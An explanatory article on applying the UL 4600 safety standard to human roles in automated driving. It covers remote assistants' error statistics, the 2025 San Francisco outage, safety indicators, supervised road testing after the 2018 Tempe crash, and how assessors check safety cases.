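Suppose the developer wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are wrong. A hundred correct answers in a row would be weak evidence for this, because an assistant who is wrong 1% of the time would still answer all 100 correctly about 37% of the time.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer needs *n* to be so large that a run without errors would be unlikely, with a chance of 5% or less, if the error rate were really as high as 1 in 1,000. So it has to solve

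0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* = 2,995. About 3,000 answers without a single error are therefore enough to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. One error raises the requirement to about 4,740 answers. As a shortcut, the number of error-free trials is about three divided by the error rate, so the 0.99 for correct answers in the worked example needs only about 300. Likewise, if 60 passengers all find the exit button, the developer can claim only that fewer than about 5% of passengers would fail.

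The arithmetic holds only if the 3,000 answers resemble the ones the claim is about. The dangerous mistake is saying "No" when the answer is "Yes". If the signals were active in only 100 of the recordings, the developer has only 100 trials of that mistake. Even with no errors, 100 trials support only a claim that its rate is below about 3%.

The answers should also come from the people who will do the work. If 70 assistants give 3,000 answers, each gives about 43, so the overall result could look good even if two or three of them often get school buses wrong. If the developer changes the camera, the screen or the wording of the question, the old answers become much weaker evidence.

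### When many vehicles ask at once

Multiplying the four figures is correct only if the events they describe are independent, and a shared cause can make them dependent. Heavy rain, for example, makes the vehicle less likely to notice a problem and also blurs the picture it sends to the assistant.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

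Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its ride service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of these were at dark signals, and ordinary traffic caused some of them. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

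The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Only 829 were in the area, so that figure must be a count of stops. SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the delivery fleet has 400 vehicles and ten assistants, who each need 15 seconds per answer. Together they can give 40 answers a minute, and on an ordinary day they get three or four requests a minute. Then the power fails and 200 vehicles request help at once. Only 20 of them get an answer within 30 seconds, and the last waits five minutes. The probability of a timely answer falls from 0.98 to 0.10, so the whole chain now succeeds less than 10% of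 the time, even though nobody in the office has made a mistake.

The fleet's ratio of assistants to cars is realistic. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

Late answers also matter more when they arrive together. The developer may have argued that a vehicle waiting at a junction is an acceptable risk because it happens rarely and other traffic can get round it, but that argument doesn't cover 180 vehicles waiting in the same district during an emergency. Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A blocked car can't move even after a prompt and correct answer, so the four-link chain needs another link for whether the car is able to move.

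A backup is most vulnerable when the cause of the main system's failure can disable it too. In principle, an ambulance crew blocked by a car can call Waymo's hotline for emergency responders, but Waymo told the city's hearing in March 2026 that the surge had also delayed answers on that line. Its own facilities had lost power too. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* (2026) reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base, which Waymo's filing doesn't mention. If that is right, the power cut disrupted both the cars' connection to the company and the company's answers.

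Multiplying error rates can make a backup look much better than it is. Suppose each assistant is wrong 1% of the time and the developer adds a second one to confirm every "go". Multiplying the two rates gives one double error in 10,000. But if half of the errors come from pictures that would mislead anybody, both assistants will make those errors together, and the true rate is about one in 200, fifty times worse.

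In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules that guarantee backup remote staff during catastrophic failures. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble during the outage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

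Waymo's main change was to make its cars ask remote staff fewer questions. It can now mark a district as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context. For a safety case, this is a better remedy than adding staff. Extra staff would help with a surge of a known size, but no company can keep enough people on duty for an earthquake, which might also break the connection. The developer would still have to show that cars that can't get an answer keep out of the way.

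Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. When the fleet was small, it was probably fair to assume that few vehicles would request confirmation at the same time. A developer can test this assumption on paper by asking, for each condition, what single event would make it fail for every vehicle in a city, then simulating that event with the current number of vehicles and staff.

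### Safety performance indicators for human roles

The fifth step turns such an assumption into something the developer can monitor. In a thesis that is a good source of measurements, Cosmin-Spanoche proposes 29 for automated trucks and prefers "leading" measures, which can reveal a weakness before a crash, to "lagging" ones such as injuries per mile. The trucks have safety drivers, so most of the measurements concern work that UL 4600 gives no credit for, but a developer can adapt them to other roles.

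One of them, "Alerts Not Acted On", is the share of alerts the person doesn't respond to. Cosmin-Spanoche uses it because it is hard to tell whether someone noticed an alert, and calls it only a partial indicator. A high share may mean that people miss alerts, or that most alerts are false and people have learned to ignore them. The thesis gives no thresholds, so a developer has to add one before using the measure as an SPI.

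Here are three SPIs for the delivery fleet, with illustrative thresholds:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 assistants' answers wrongly tell a vehicle that it may go. | Each quarter, auditors check 3,000 answers on which a vehicle could have moved off against independent recordings. | 7 wrong answers | Vehicles stop moving off on an assistant's answer alone. |
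| Answers arrive within 30 seconds. | The control room counts late answers in every five-minute period. | 5 late answers | The fleet takes no new trips, and vehicles park before they reach the affected area. |
| Depot workers diagnose sensor warnings correctly. | The maintenance system counts warnings that a worker cleared as false and that return within 24 hours. | More than 1 in 50 in a month | A second worker checks every clearance until the developer finds the cause. |

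The threshold of seven allows for chance. If exactly 1 in 1,000 answers were wrong, a sample of 3,000 would contain three errors on average, but it would contain four or more in about a third of quarters and seven or more in only about 3%. The drawback is that the SPI reacts slowly. If the error rate doubled to 2 in 1,000, the sample would reach seven errors in only about 40% of quarters. The developer should therefore also investigate every wrong "go" and take a larger sample after a quarter with four to six of them.

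The second SPI uses five-minute periods because a yearly average can stay high despite a surge of late answers. If 1% of requests come during surges, when only 10% of answers are on time, and 98.9% are on time otherwise, the yearly average is still 98%. In the fleet of 400, five late answers in five minutes would happen by chance only two or three times a year. Tracking the number of requests gives an even earlier warning, since requests increase before answers slow down. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic signals that aren't working.

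The third SPI concerns a worker's judgement, which the developer can't observe directly. A warning that comes back the next day suggests the worker was wrong to clear it. The measure misses faults that take longer to return, so it works best alongside the cracked covers that the developer plants. Counting completed training courses would be easier, but the completion rate could stay at 100% while the diagnoses got worse.

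The last column matters as much as the threshold. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of the service. A developer can shorten such a delay by deciding beforehand who may stop the fleet and at what threshold.

Managers can also act before any SPI changes. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, ahead of storms, after its cars caused some traffic backups during flooding the week before. An early pause removes the need for hundreds of quick answers, but it relies on a manager to read the forecast and decide in time. If a safety case counts on that decision, the developer also needs evidence for it, such as a record of how many hours before each storm the last vehicle left the road.

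## Why test vehicles with safety drivers fall outside the standard

The Lucid robotaxis that Nuro and Uber plan to run in the San Francisco Bay Area began supervised road tests in December 2025 (De Boer, 2026, *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver*). On 24 November 2026 the companies announced that they had started testing with the driver's seat empty (GeekRadar, 2026, *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty*). UL 4600 treats these two stages very differently, even if the cars and streets are the same.

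Exclusion d in UL's scope text puts road testing of prototypes outside the standard to the degree that the safety argument "takes credit for a human performing and/or supervising the dynamic driving task". ULSE states more broadly in a press release that the standard does not cover road testing, but a safety case should follow the more precise scope text. The exclusion applies only to the part of the argument that relies on the human. A prototype that drives with nobody supervising it isn't excluded, because its safety argument doesn't rely on a human driver or supervisor.

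Much of what a supervised prototype does also stays in scope. UL's introduction to the exclusions says that the standard covers aspects of the item during supervised operation, provided that they don't relate to arguing that the supervision is effective. For a test version of the small delivery vehicle, that divides the questions roughly like this:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| How often does the vehicle fail to detect a pedestrian? | Does the safety driver notice when it does? |
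| Does the vehicle release control when the safety driver brakes? | Does the safety driver brake soon enough? |
| Do the test instruments record accurate data? | Is the safety driver trained, rested and awake? |
| Can a fault in the test equipment disable the vehicle's brakes? | Does the vehicle need one safety driver or two? |

A developer could have good answers to every question that UL 4600 covers and still be running a dangerous test, so it shouldn't use the standard to assure a city that its supervised road tests are safe.

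### The supervisor carries the safety of the test

Developers test prototypes on the road partly to find out how they fail. If a developer could already show that its vehicle was acceptably safe on its own, it wouldn't need a safety driver. Until then, the argument that the test is safe has to rely on a person catching the failures, which depends on that person's alertness and reactions. UL 4600 doesn't cover these human factors.

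On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted from a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

The automated system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

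Uber's automated driving system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in such situations, to allow for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. After that second, the system still didn't brake hard, because the design allowed emergency braking only when it would prevent a crash, and it was too late for that. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars.

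Preventing the crash depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and it also blamed Uber's safety culture. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one. Each vehicle had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The company also had no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying proper attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had a valid licence, plenty of driving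 experience and training in the system, and the NTSB found that none of these was a factor. The claim that trained, licensed staff supervised every test would have been true on the evening of the crash, but it would not have shown that the operator was paying attention.

UL 4600 didn't exist in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An assessor applying it to the vehicle alone would have had good reason to reject any claim that the vehicle avoided pedestrians, since it couldn't predict this pedestrian's path. But the safety driver's phone, the empty second seat and the unwatched in-cab videos would all have been out of scope. The probable cause that the NTSB identified lies entirely in the part of the safety argument that the standard doesn't cover.

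### A separate safety case for road tests

A developer that uses safety drivers therefore needs a safety case for the testing itself. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, outlined one a year before UL published its standard. They hold that a credible case must show three things:

1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
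2. The supervisor deals with the failure adequately.
3. The pattern of failures is one that people can supervise effectively.

The safety driver in Tempe was not alert, but even an alert driver who sees the problem in time may swerve into a cyclist or brake so hard that the car behind can't stop. The developer therefore needs evidence of what its drivers do after they notice a problem, and can collect it on a closed track by making a vehicle malfunction without warning.

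The requirement about the pattern of failures concerns the vehicle, and developers are more likely to forget it. If the delivery vehicle sometimes drifts slowly towards the kerb, an attentive person has several seconds to correct it. But at 25 miles per hour it travels about 11 metres every second, so even an excellent safety driver may be unable to correct a sudden swerve into the oncoming lane in time. More training wouldn't help much. The developer could limit how sharply the software may steer during tests, so that any wrong turn begins gently enough for a person to stop it.

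Uber's changes after the crash fall into the same categories. To keep operators alert, the company put a second person back in each vehicle, limited work in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It trained operators in emergency manoeuvres, which affects how well they handle a failure. It also changed how the vehicle fails, by phasing out the one-second delay, allowing emergency braking even when it can only make a crash less severe, and keeping Volvo's braking system switched on. The NTSB wrote that the second operator and the new monitoring "begin to address" the poor oversight.

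### Why a better vehicle can be harder to supervise

Koopman and Osyk treat the supervisor and the vehicle as one combined system. The rate of failures that other road users experience includes the vehicle's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor doesn't handle successfully. That share changes as the vehicle improves, because how well a person supervises depends on how often failures occur. Supervision can get worse faster than the vehicle gets better, so improving the vehicle doesn't always make testing safer.

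The figures in this example are illustrative:

| The vehicle fails once every | The safety driver misses | A missed failure happens every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% of failures | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 20% of failures | 50,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | 50% of failures | 2,000,000 miles |

In the second row, the vehicle is ten times more reliable than in the first, but the driver is twenty times more likely to miss a failure, so missed failures are twice as frequent. A fleet of 50 test vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day would go from one missed failure every 20 days to one every 10. Whether a missed failure causes a crash depends on luck.

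The driver might get so much worse because failures become rarer. A driver who covers 100 miles per shift meets a failure about once every ten shifts at first, and then once every hundred, or about every five months. It is difficult to stay ready to brake for that long. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, and concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times.

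The effect fades in the last row because a vehicle that hardly ever fails leaves few uncorrected failures, even with an inattentive supervisor. The danger is greatest in between, when failures are rare enough to bore the driver but still too common for the vehicle to run without one.

The driver still makes testing safer in the second row, where the vehicle alone would have an uncorrected failure every 10,000 miles, five times as often as with the driver. A developer shouldn't relax supervision because the vehicle is improving, and should review the testing safety case whenever the failure rate changes substantially, since even an improvement in the software may make a previously sound argument wrong.

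Measuring how many failures drivers miss also becomes harder as failures become rarer. About 300 failures in a row without a miss would support a claim that drivers miss fewer than 1%. At one failure per 1,000 miles, a fleet encounters 300 failures in 300,000 miles. At one per 10,000, it needs three million miles, and the software will have changed many times by then. Planting failures on a test track gives faster results, but the developer should treat them as a best case because the drivers know they are being tested.

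### SAE J3018 and other guidance

UL's exclusion leaves a gap that other documents partly fill. The main one is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, usually called J3018. SAE first issued it in March 2015. The latest revision seems to be from December 2020, and GlobalSpec's catalogue lists that version as active.

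J3018 covers road tests of Level 3 to 5 prototypes with a safety driver in the vehicle, whom SAE calls an in-vehicle fallback test driver. The 2020 revision added material from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), which also recommends procedures for before and after each shift. SAE reclassified J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice at the same time.

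Some of its advice is directly useful as evidence for the three requirements. According to SAE International's rationale for the document:

- Novice testers should work alongside experienced ones, to learn how to react in various situations.
- Managers should tell testers about hardware and software updates that change how the vehicle performs.
- Testers should report unexpected behaviour accurately and consistently.
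- Nobody should tune the driving software during a test until a qualified person has judged that the change doesn't create unacceptable risk.
- Engineers should check that added test equipment doesn't interfere with the original vehicle's systems.

The last of these is relevant to the Tempe crash. Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking because of possible radar interference. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars, which let both systems run together.

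A safety case also can't treat following J3018 as evidence that the developer used sound engineering methods to find and reduce the vehicle's hazards, because SAE assumes the developer has already done so. The guidance doesn't cover tests on closed tracks or how to collect and keep data about the drivers' performance, which a developer needs to show that the drivers stay alert.

J3018's biggest omission is remote safety drivers. SAE defined the term "remote fallback test driver" in 2020 but gave no guidance on the role, because too little was published or known about that kind of testing, and said it planned to cover the role in a future version. Six years later, a developer that supervises prototypes from an office still can't use J3018 for remote supervision. BSI's newer guide to the human factors of remote operation is a better place to start, although the developer would have to adapt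 it for vehicles that are expected to fail. The AVSC's 2026 practice on remote assistants is not a substitute, because it covers a different job from remote safety driving.

J3018 gives guidance on practice, but a developer still has to write the safety argument. The three requirements from Koopman and Osyk can serve as the main claims, and compliance with J3018 can be part of the evidence for the two that concern the driver. The claim about the failure pattern needs separate evidence from the vehicle's logs, such as how many seconds a person would have had to react to each recorded failure.

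### Which test data can support a driverless case

UL 4600 doesn't forbid developers from using data collected with safety drivers to support claims about a driverless vehicle. Its scope includes testing and field data collection, as well as the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased test data. But claims about the driverless vehicle can't rely on what the safety drivers contributed during testing.

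Crash statistics from supervised driving don't measure the safety of the car alone, because a driver could correct it at any point. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) discusses Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a feature that a driver must watch constantly, and concludes that a credible safety case for it has to evaluate the person and the automation together. The statistics also depend on the baseline. Cars using the feature come out about seven times safer than the average driver, but 1.7 times safer than Teslas that people drive manually with modern safety functions.

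The table shows how a developer might sort its test data for a driverless UL 4600 case.

| Data from supervised tests | Use in the driverless case |
|---|---|
| What the vehicle detected, compared with an independent record | Good evidence, if the sensors, software and ODD are the same |
| Manoeuvres that the vehicle completed without a takeover | Useful, if the developer also checks what kinds of situation are missing |
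| What the vehicle did just before a takeover | Evidence of a possible failure |
| A simulation of what it would have done next | Useful, if the developer shows that the simulation is accurate |
| Crash rates with a safety driver on board | No evidence that the vehicle is safe alone |
| Safety drivers' reaction times | None; they belong in the testing safety case |

Situations missing from test data are easy to overlook. Suppose safety drivers in the delivery vehicle always take the wheel before a busy school gate because they don't trust the software there. After a year, the data contains thousands of smooth trips and almost no automated driving past a school gate. The records are accurate but biased towards easy miles. The developer has to test the vehicle at school gates under supervision or exclude them from the operational design domain (ODD).

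A developer who stops taking credit for the human must also search the vehicle's design for functions that rely on a driver. Uber's one-second delay, for example, made some sense only with an attentive operator. A test vehicle may have many such functions, such as sounding a buzzer when it detects a confusing object, and the developer must replace each of these responses before removing the driver. If the new response changes how the vehicle drives, the old data about that behaviour no longer counts. Safety drivers also do unplanned work, such as wiping a muddy camera or moving the car for an ambulance, which a developer can identify by asking them to write down everything they do in a week.

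### Counting takeovers

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the vehicle would have done. UL's scope text has no rule for counting takeovers in a driverless case, so the developer has to choose a method and defend it. A cautious one would be:

1. Record every takeover, including those that the driver thinks were unnecessary.
2. Simulate what the vehicle would have done without it.
3. Count it as a vehicle failure if the vehicle would have caused harm, or if the answer is unclear.
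4. Search the miles without takeovers for failures that the driver missed.

Suppose that the delivery fleet drives 200,000 test miles with no crashes and 40 takeovers. By the rule of three, this record supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the vehicle with its safety drivers crashes less than once per 67,000 miles. Simulations of the takeovers suggest that without a driver the vehicle would have been fine in 25 cases and hit something in 5, while the other 10 are unclear. The vehicle alone would therefore have crashed between 5 and 15 times, or once every 13,000 to 40,000 miles. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than the one claimed for the vehicle with its safety drivers.

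Counting only the 5, as developers will be inclined to do, leaves out near misses. If the simulated vehicle stops ten centimetres from a pedestrian after a takeover, it would have hit a slightly different pedestrian. The result also depends on the simulation, and UL 4600 explicitly covers the effects of inaccurate simulation models. If the simulated pedestrian always jumps out of the way, the vehicle will look safer than it is.

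The developer also can't discount the 5 situations by fixing the software. If the new version passes all 5 in simulation, that shows it handles those 5, but not how often it will fail in other ways. Measuring that takes new miles or new tests.

The opposite error is to treat every takeover as a crash. Safety drivers often take over out of caution, so this would make a good vehicle look unsafe. For the 25 harmless takeovers, the developer should keep the records and simulations so that an assessor can check a sample. It shouldn't try to lower the number by criticising drivers who intervene too early. Those drivers would then wait longer before taking the wheel, which would make the data look better but the tests more dangerous.

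### The first trip with an empty seat

Companies often call the first driverless trips "testing". In the Lucid programme, Uber employees will ride before the public launch, which the companies are aiming for in early 2027. Koopman argues in *Tesla robotaxi deployment in Austin* that, in safety terms, the launch happens when the safety driver first leaves the vehicle, whatever the company calls the trip, because from then on any driving mistake can cause a crash.

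Exclusion d depends on crediting a human with keeping the vehicle safe, so calling a vehicle a prototype doesn't keep it out of scope once that credit is gone. A developer that wants to follow UL 4600 should therefore finish its safety case before the first driverless mile on a public road, even if the first paying passenger is months away. A small fleet on a few quiet streets has a smaller total risk, and the developer can say so, with a narrow ODD to match. But the fleet's small size doesn't reduce the risk to a pedestrian who crosses in front of one of its cars, and the pedestrian hasn't agreed to that risk.

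### Monitors, chase cars and other borderline cases

Robotaxi services in 2025 and 2026 have also used arrangements between a safety driver and an empty car. Tesla's service in Austin used several within a year. It opened in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat, and in September Jalopnik's *Tesla's Robotaxi Tech Is So Revolutionary* reported that the company was moving the monitor to the driver's seat.

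In a UL 4600 case, a monitor who has to step in is a supervisor whether they sit in the driver's seat or the passenger seat. The choice of seat matters a great deal in the testing safety case, though. Koopman noted that it was unclear how far the person in the passenger seat could control the car. A monitor without a brake pedal might notice every failure but be unable to do anything about most of them. J3018 may not fit such a monitor, because it describes a fallback driver.

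In January 2026 Tesla began some rides in Austin with nobody from the company on board. The Drive's *The Tesla robotaxis roaming Austin without safety monitors* (2026) reported that other cars with monitors inside were following the robotaxis. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported that nobody had officially confirmed the purpose of those cars. If the people in them could stop the robotaxi, they were supervising it from outside, and the safety argument would still take credit for human supervision. If they only recorded how it drove, they were collecting data, which is within UL 4600's scope.

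Even in that case the data would need correcting, because a car following close behind a robotaxi keeps other traffic from rear-ending it. Miles driven with an escort therefore provide little evidence about rear-end collisions, which matter for a vehicle that might brake unexpectedly. The escort arrangement was probably temporary, since *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), from the vendor blog Basenor, reported in June that the whole Austin fleet was running unsupervised.

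Tesla told California's utilities regulator that all the vehicles it uses for paid rides in the state operate at Level 2, with a human in the driver's seat who must be ready to take over at any time. UL 4600 gives no credit for that human, and J3018 excludes Level 2 systems, so neither document covers the driver's supervision, which is the most important part of the safety argument. Koopman and Osyk suggest that an approach like theirs could also work for highly capable production vehicles that still need a driver, which seems a reasonable place to start.

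Remote safety drivers are simpler to classify under UL 4600 because exclusion d covers anyone supervising a prototype, wherever they are. A company that moves its safety drivers from the car to an office probably worsens their working conditions, but it still relies on them. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, doubts that anyone will remove human drivers completely this decade, so assessors can expect more such cases.

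A law could also require a person in a vehicle that doesn't need one. On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council voted 7–6 to require a human monitor with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator in every robotaxi. FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles* reported that the mayor could still veto the ordinance, which would otherwise take effect in October 2027. A developer with a complete driverless safety case wouldn't have to rewrite its claims for such a city, as long as it took no credit for the monitor. But it would have to add a hazard, because a monitor who hasn't needed to act for months may grab the wheel while the vehicle is steering around a cyclist, and the vehicle's response is within the standard's scope.

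## Checking the finished argument and reading a claim of conformance

A developer that claims conformance with UL 4600 needs two checks of its safety case. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team judge the technical substance. An independent assessor mainly checks that the safety case covers every requirement and that each claim leads to evidence. Koopman describes this division in his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which predates the second edition. UL revised the assessment requirements for that edition and renamed the "self-audit" a "self-assessment", so the current text is the better source for details.

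### Who asks which question

Suppose the delivery fleet's safety case claims that assistants answer questions about school buses correctly at least 97% of the time. In the self-assessment, somebody has to ask whether the trials included enough buses in low sun and whether 97% is high enough. The independent assessor asks whether the safety case links the claim to the trial results, whether the trials used the current screen, and whether another claim covers the cases where assistants answer wrongly.

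The independent assessor could approve all of this without considering whether 97% is enough. The development team must decide that, and its members may know much more about lidar than about fatigue, so the developer should include a human factors specialist in the self-assessment.

The independent assessor may work for the company being assessed. Deborah Prince, who managed the UL 4600 programme, said on the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *UL 4600* that the director of engineering shouldn't assess the engineering department, but that a group responsible for safety evaluation could, according to the episode's machine-made transcript. For claims about people, the assessor should also be independent of the operations department, which usually employs the remote staff and sets their shifts.

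The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case or show it to any third party. According to Koopman, the assessment report covers how far the safety case meets the requirements but leaves out its contents. UL's standards organisation doesn't sell assessments, and a developer doesn't have to hire UL's separate commercial company for one. Prince didn't expect cars to carry a UL label like those on household appliances, and compared the assessment to a paper audit.

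### Six faults in arguments about people

An assessor should start by listing the people the safety case relies on, because the other checks need that list to be complete. Unnamed human roles are often implied by sentences that mention no person, such as "sensors are cleaned daily" or "stranded vehicles are recovered". For each such sentence, the assessor can ask who does the work. The assessor can also check whether each job on the depot and control room staff lists appears in the safety case.

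People outside the company are easier to miss. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that a truck flashes amber lights after a crash to show that it has immobilised itself and that emergency responders may approach. The signal works only if responders know what it means, so a safety case that relies on it has to name them. Aurora's published guide for responders and its regular meetings with them could be part of the evidence.

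The next fault is that the developer has relabelled a supervisor as an assistant. The clearest sign is that the person acts without a request from the vehicle, which a reviewer can check in the control-room logs if they record who started each session. Tesla wrote to Senator Markey that its remote staff can't connect to cars at will, because software assigns each connection.

Aurora's public account is less clear. Its letter to Markey describes specialists who respond to a truck's requests. According to its safety report, they also "remotely monitor" the fleet and may start a support session themselves. Aurora trains them to detect "potential irregularities in system and vehicle performance" as a defence against security threats. They are supervisors only if Aurora's safety case relies on them to spot driving errors. An assessor could check this by asking which claims in the safety case would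 fail if the specialists missed every irregularity for a month.

The assessor should then look for two branches of the argument that rely on the same job title, with no claim about how one person can do both jobs at once. Suppose the delivery fleet has two assistants on duty at night. One branch relies on them to answer vehicles' questions within 30 seconds, and another relies on them to deal with crashes. Each branch looks sound alone, but a crash creates both demands. While one assistant talks to the ambulance service and the other to the police, the vehicles stuck behind the crash send questions about how to get past, and nobody answers.

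A developer can reserve staff for incidents. Waymo has a separate Event Response Team for collisions and other complex work, although an assessor should check whether its members also answer ordinary requests. The robotaxi company Zoox watches how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available.

A training certificate offered as proof of performance is easy to recognise, because all the evidence about the person dates from before their first day of real work. Motional's training takes about 60 days, which is thorough but doesn't show how often its staff are right. Evidence about maintenance has the same problem. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* gives the example of a claim that the company can maintain its vehicles adequately, with maintenance requirements, procedures and guidelines as possible evidence. Those documents show what Aurora has told its staff to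 do, so an assessor would also want inspection results, which Aurora's safety report lists among the data it may use for safety metrics.

If a branch of the argument ends with a person's action, and no other claim covers a late, wrong or missing action, the safety case has no fallback if that action fails. Where there is a fallback, the assessor has to check that it is safe too. Waymo told Markey that its system pulls over when it detects a collision, whether or not an assistant confirms it. But the Cruise car was also pulling over when it dragged a trapped pedestrian in 2023, so a developer with this fallback needs a further claim that the car checks for people underneath before it moves. Aurora's truck immobilises itself once it has stopped after an impact, which avoids dragging anybody but may leave the truck in a traffic lane.

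Finally, the assessor should look for measurements that continue after release. A safety case may have dozens of SPIs for the vehicle but none for people, or it may measure only how fast people work. Motional evaluates its remote staff partly by how quickly they connect and resolve a request and whether they complete it successfully. An assistant who quickly but wrongly sends a car past a school bus would do well on both measures, unless "successfully" includes making the right decision. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) includes SPIs among its terms, so an assessor could ask which of them concern remote staff.

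Waymo measures correctness as well as handling time, and takes assistants off live work after a mistake until they have retrained. This addresses individual mistakes, but the safety case also needs a threshold for mistakes across the whole group. If twenty assistants each make one mistake in the same week, that suggests a problem with the screen or the question.

An auditor can find a missing fallback or a missing measurement from the documents alone. Finding a supervisor whom the argument describes as something else usually takes logs, interviews and some time in the control room. When TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, it visited a site for several days. Waymo says the auditors also checked whether the work there counted as assistance or as remote driving.

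### How operators use the standard

Operators' public documents more often mention UL 4600 than claim conformance with it. ULSE explains that companies may use the standard as guidance rather than as a certification programme, and cites a Waymo paper on its safety case approach and Aurora's *Safety Case 101* as examples.

Aurora mentions UL 4600 only briefly. The company names UL 4600 and ISO 26262 as standards that use the term "safety case", and says it adapted its own approach from the best practices of other industries. Its 2025 report lists UL 4600 among several standards "applicable to self-driving technology". Neither mention of UL 4600 is a claim of conformance.

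Aurora's practice of writing a separate safety case for each use does fit UL 4600 well, though. Cases for trucks with a vehicle operator include claims about the operator's hiring, training and procedures and how easily the operator can control the truck. For driverless trucks, Aurora drops those claims and has to replace them with others. An assessor could therefore apply UL 4600 to the driverless case without first separating out the credit for a safety driver.

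TÜV SÜD has also audited Waymo's safety case programme. Waymo reported in November 2025 that the auditors interviewed its staff and reviewed how it creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the process. According to Waymo, they found that the programme followed the AVSC's best practice on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments. The announcement doesn't mention UL 4600. The auditors checked Waymo's process for building safety cases, though, and about two months after the announcement an assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

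None of the seven companies that answered Markey mentioned UL 4600 in its letter, even though the questions concerned safety and remote staff. The table compares five of the companies.

| Company | Remote staff, in its own account | Standards and guidance it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise trucks that ask for help; can't drive them | UL 4600 as "applicable"; AVSC best practices, which it says it follows |
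| Waymo | Advise cars that ask for help; a senior team handles collisions | AVSC best practices and ISO 15026-2; also UL 4600, according to ULSE |
| Motional | Approve or suggest plans; not a "failsafe" | None in its letter |
| Tesla | Answer requests; may drive a car as a last resort | ISO 21434, on cybersecurity |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and guide cars that ask for help | SAE recommendations and California's rules for remote staff |

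The industry now seems to prefer the AVSC's documents as its benchmark. Aurora says in *Guiding the Industry* that it meets and exceeds the new best practice on safety cases. This claim is informative, but the AVSC is purely an industry body, unlike the panel that approved UL 4600.

### What a regulator or buyer can conclude

If a city receives a one-page statement that the delivery vehicle's safety case conforms to UL 4600, it learns that the developer's own experts and an independent assessor have examined the case. It can also expect the case to cover how the vehicle responds to remote commands and what it does when the connection fails, and to identify the contributions of maintainers, passengers and bystanders.

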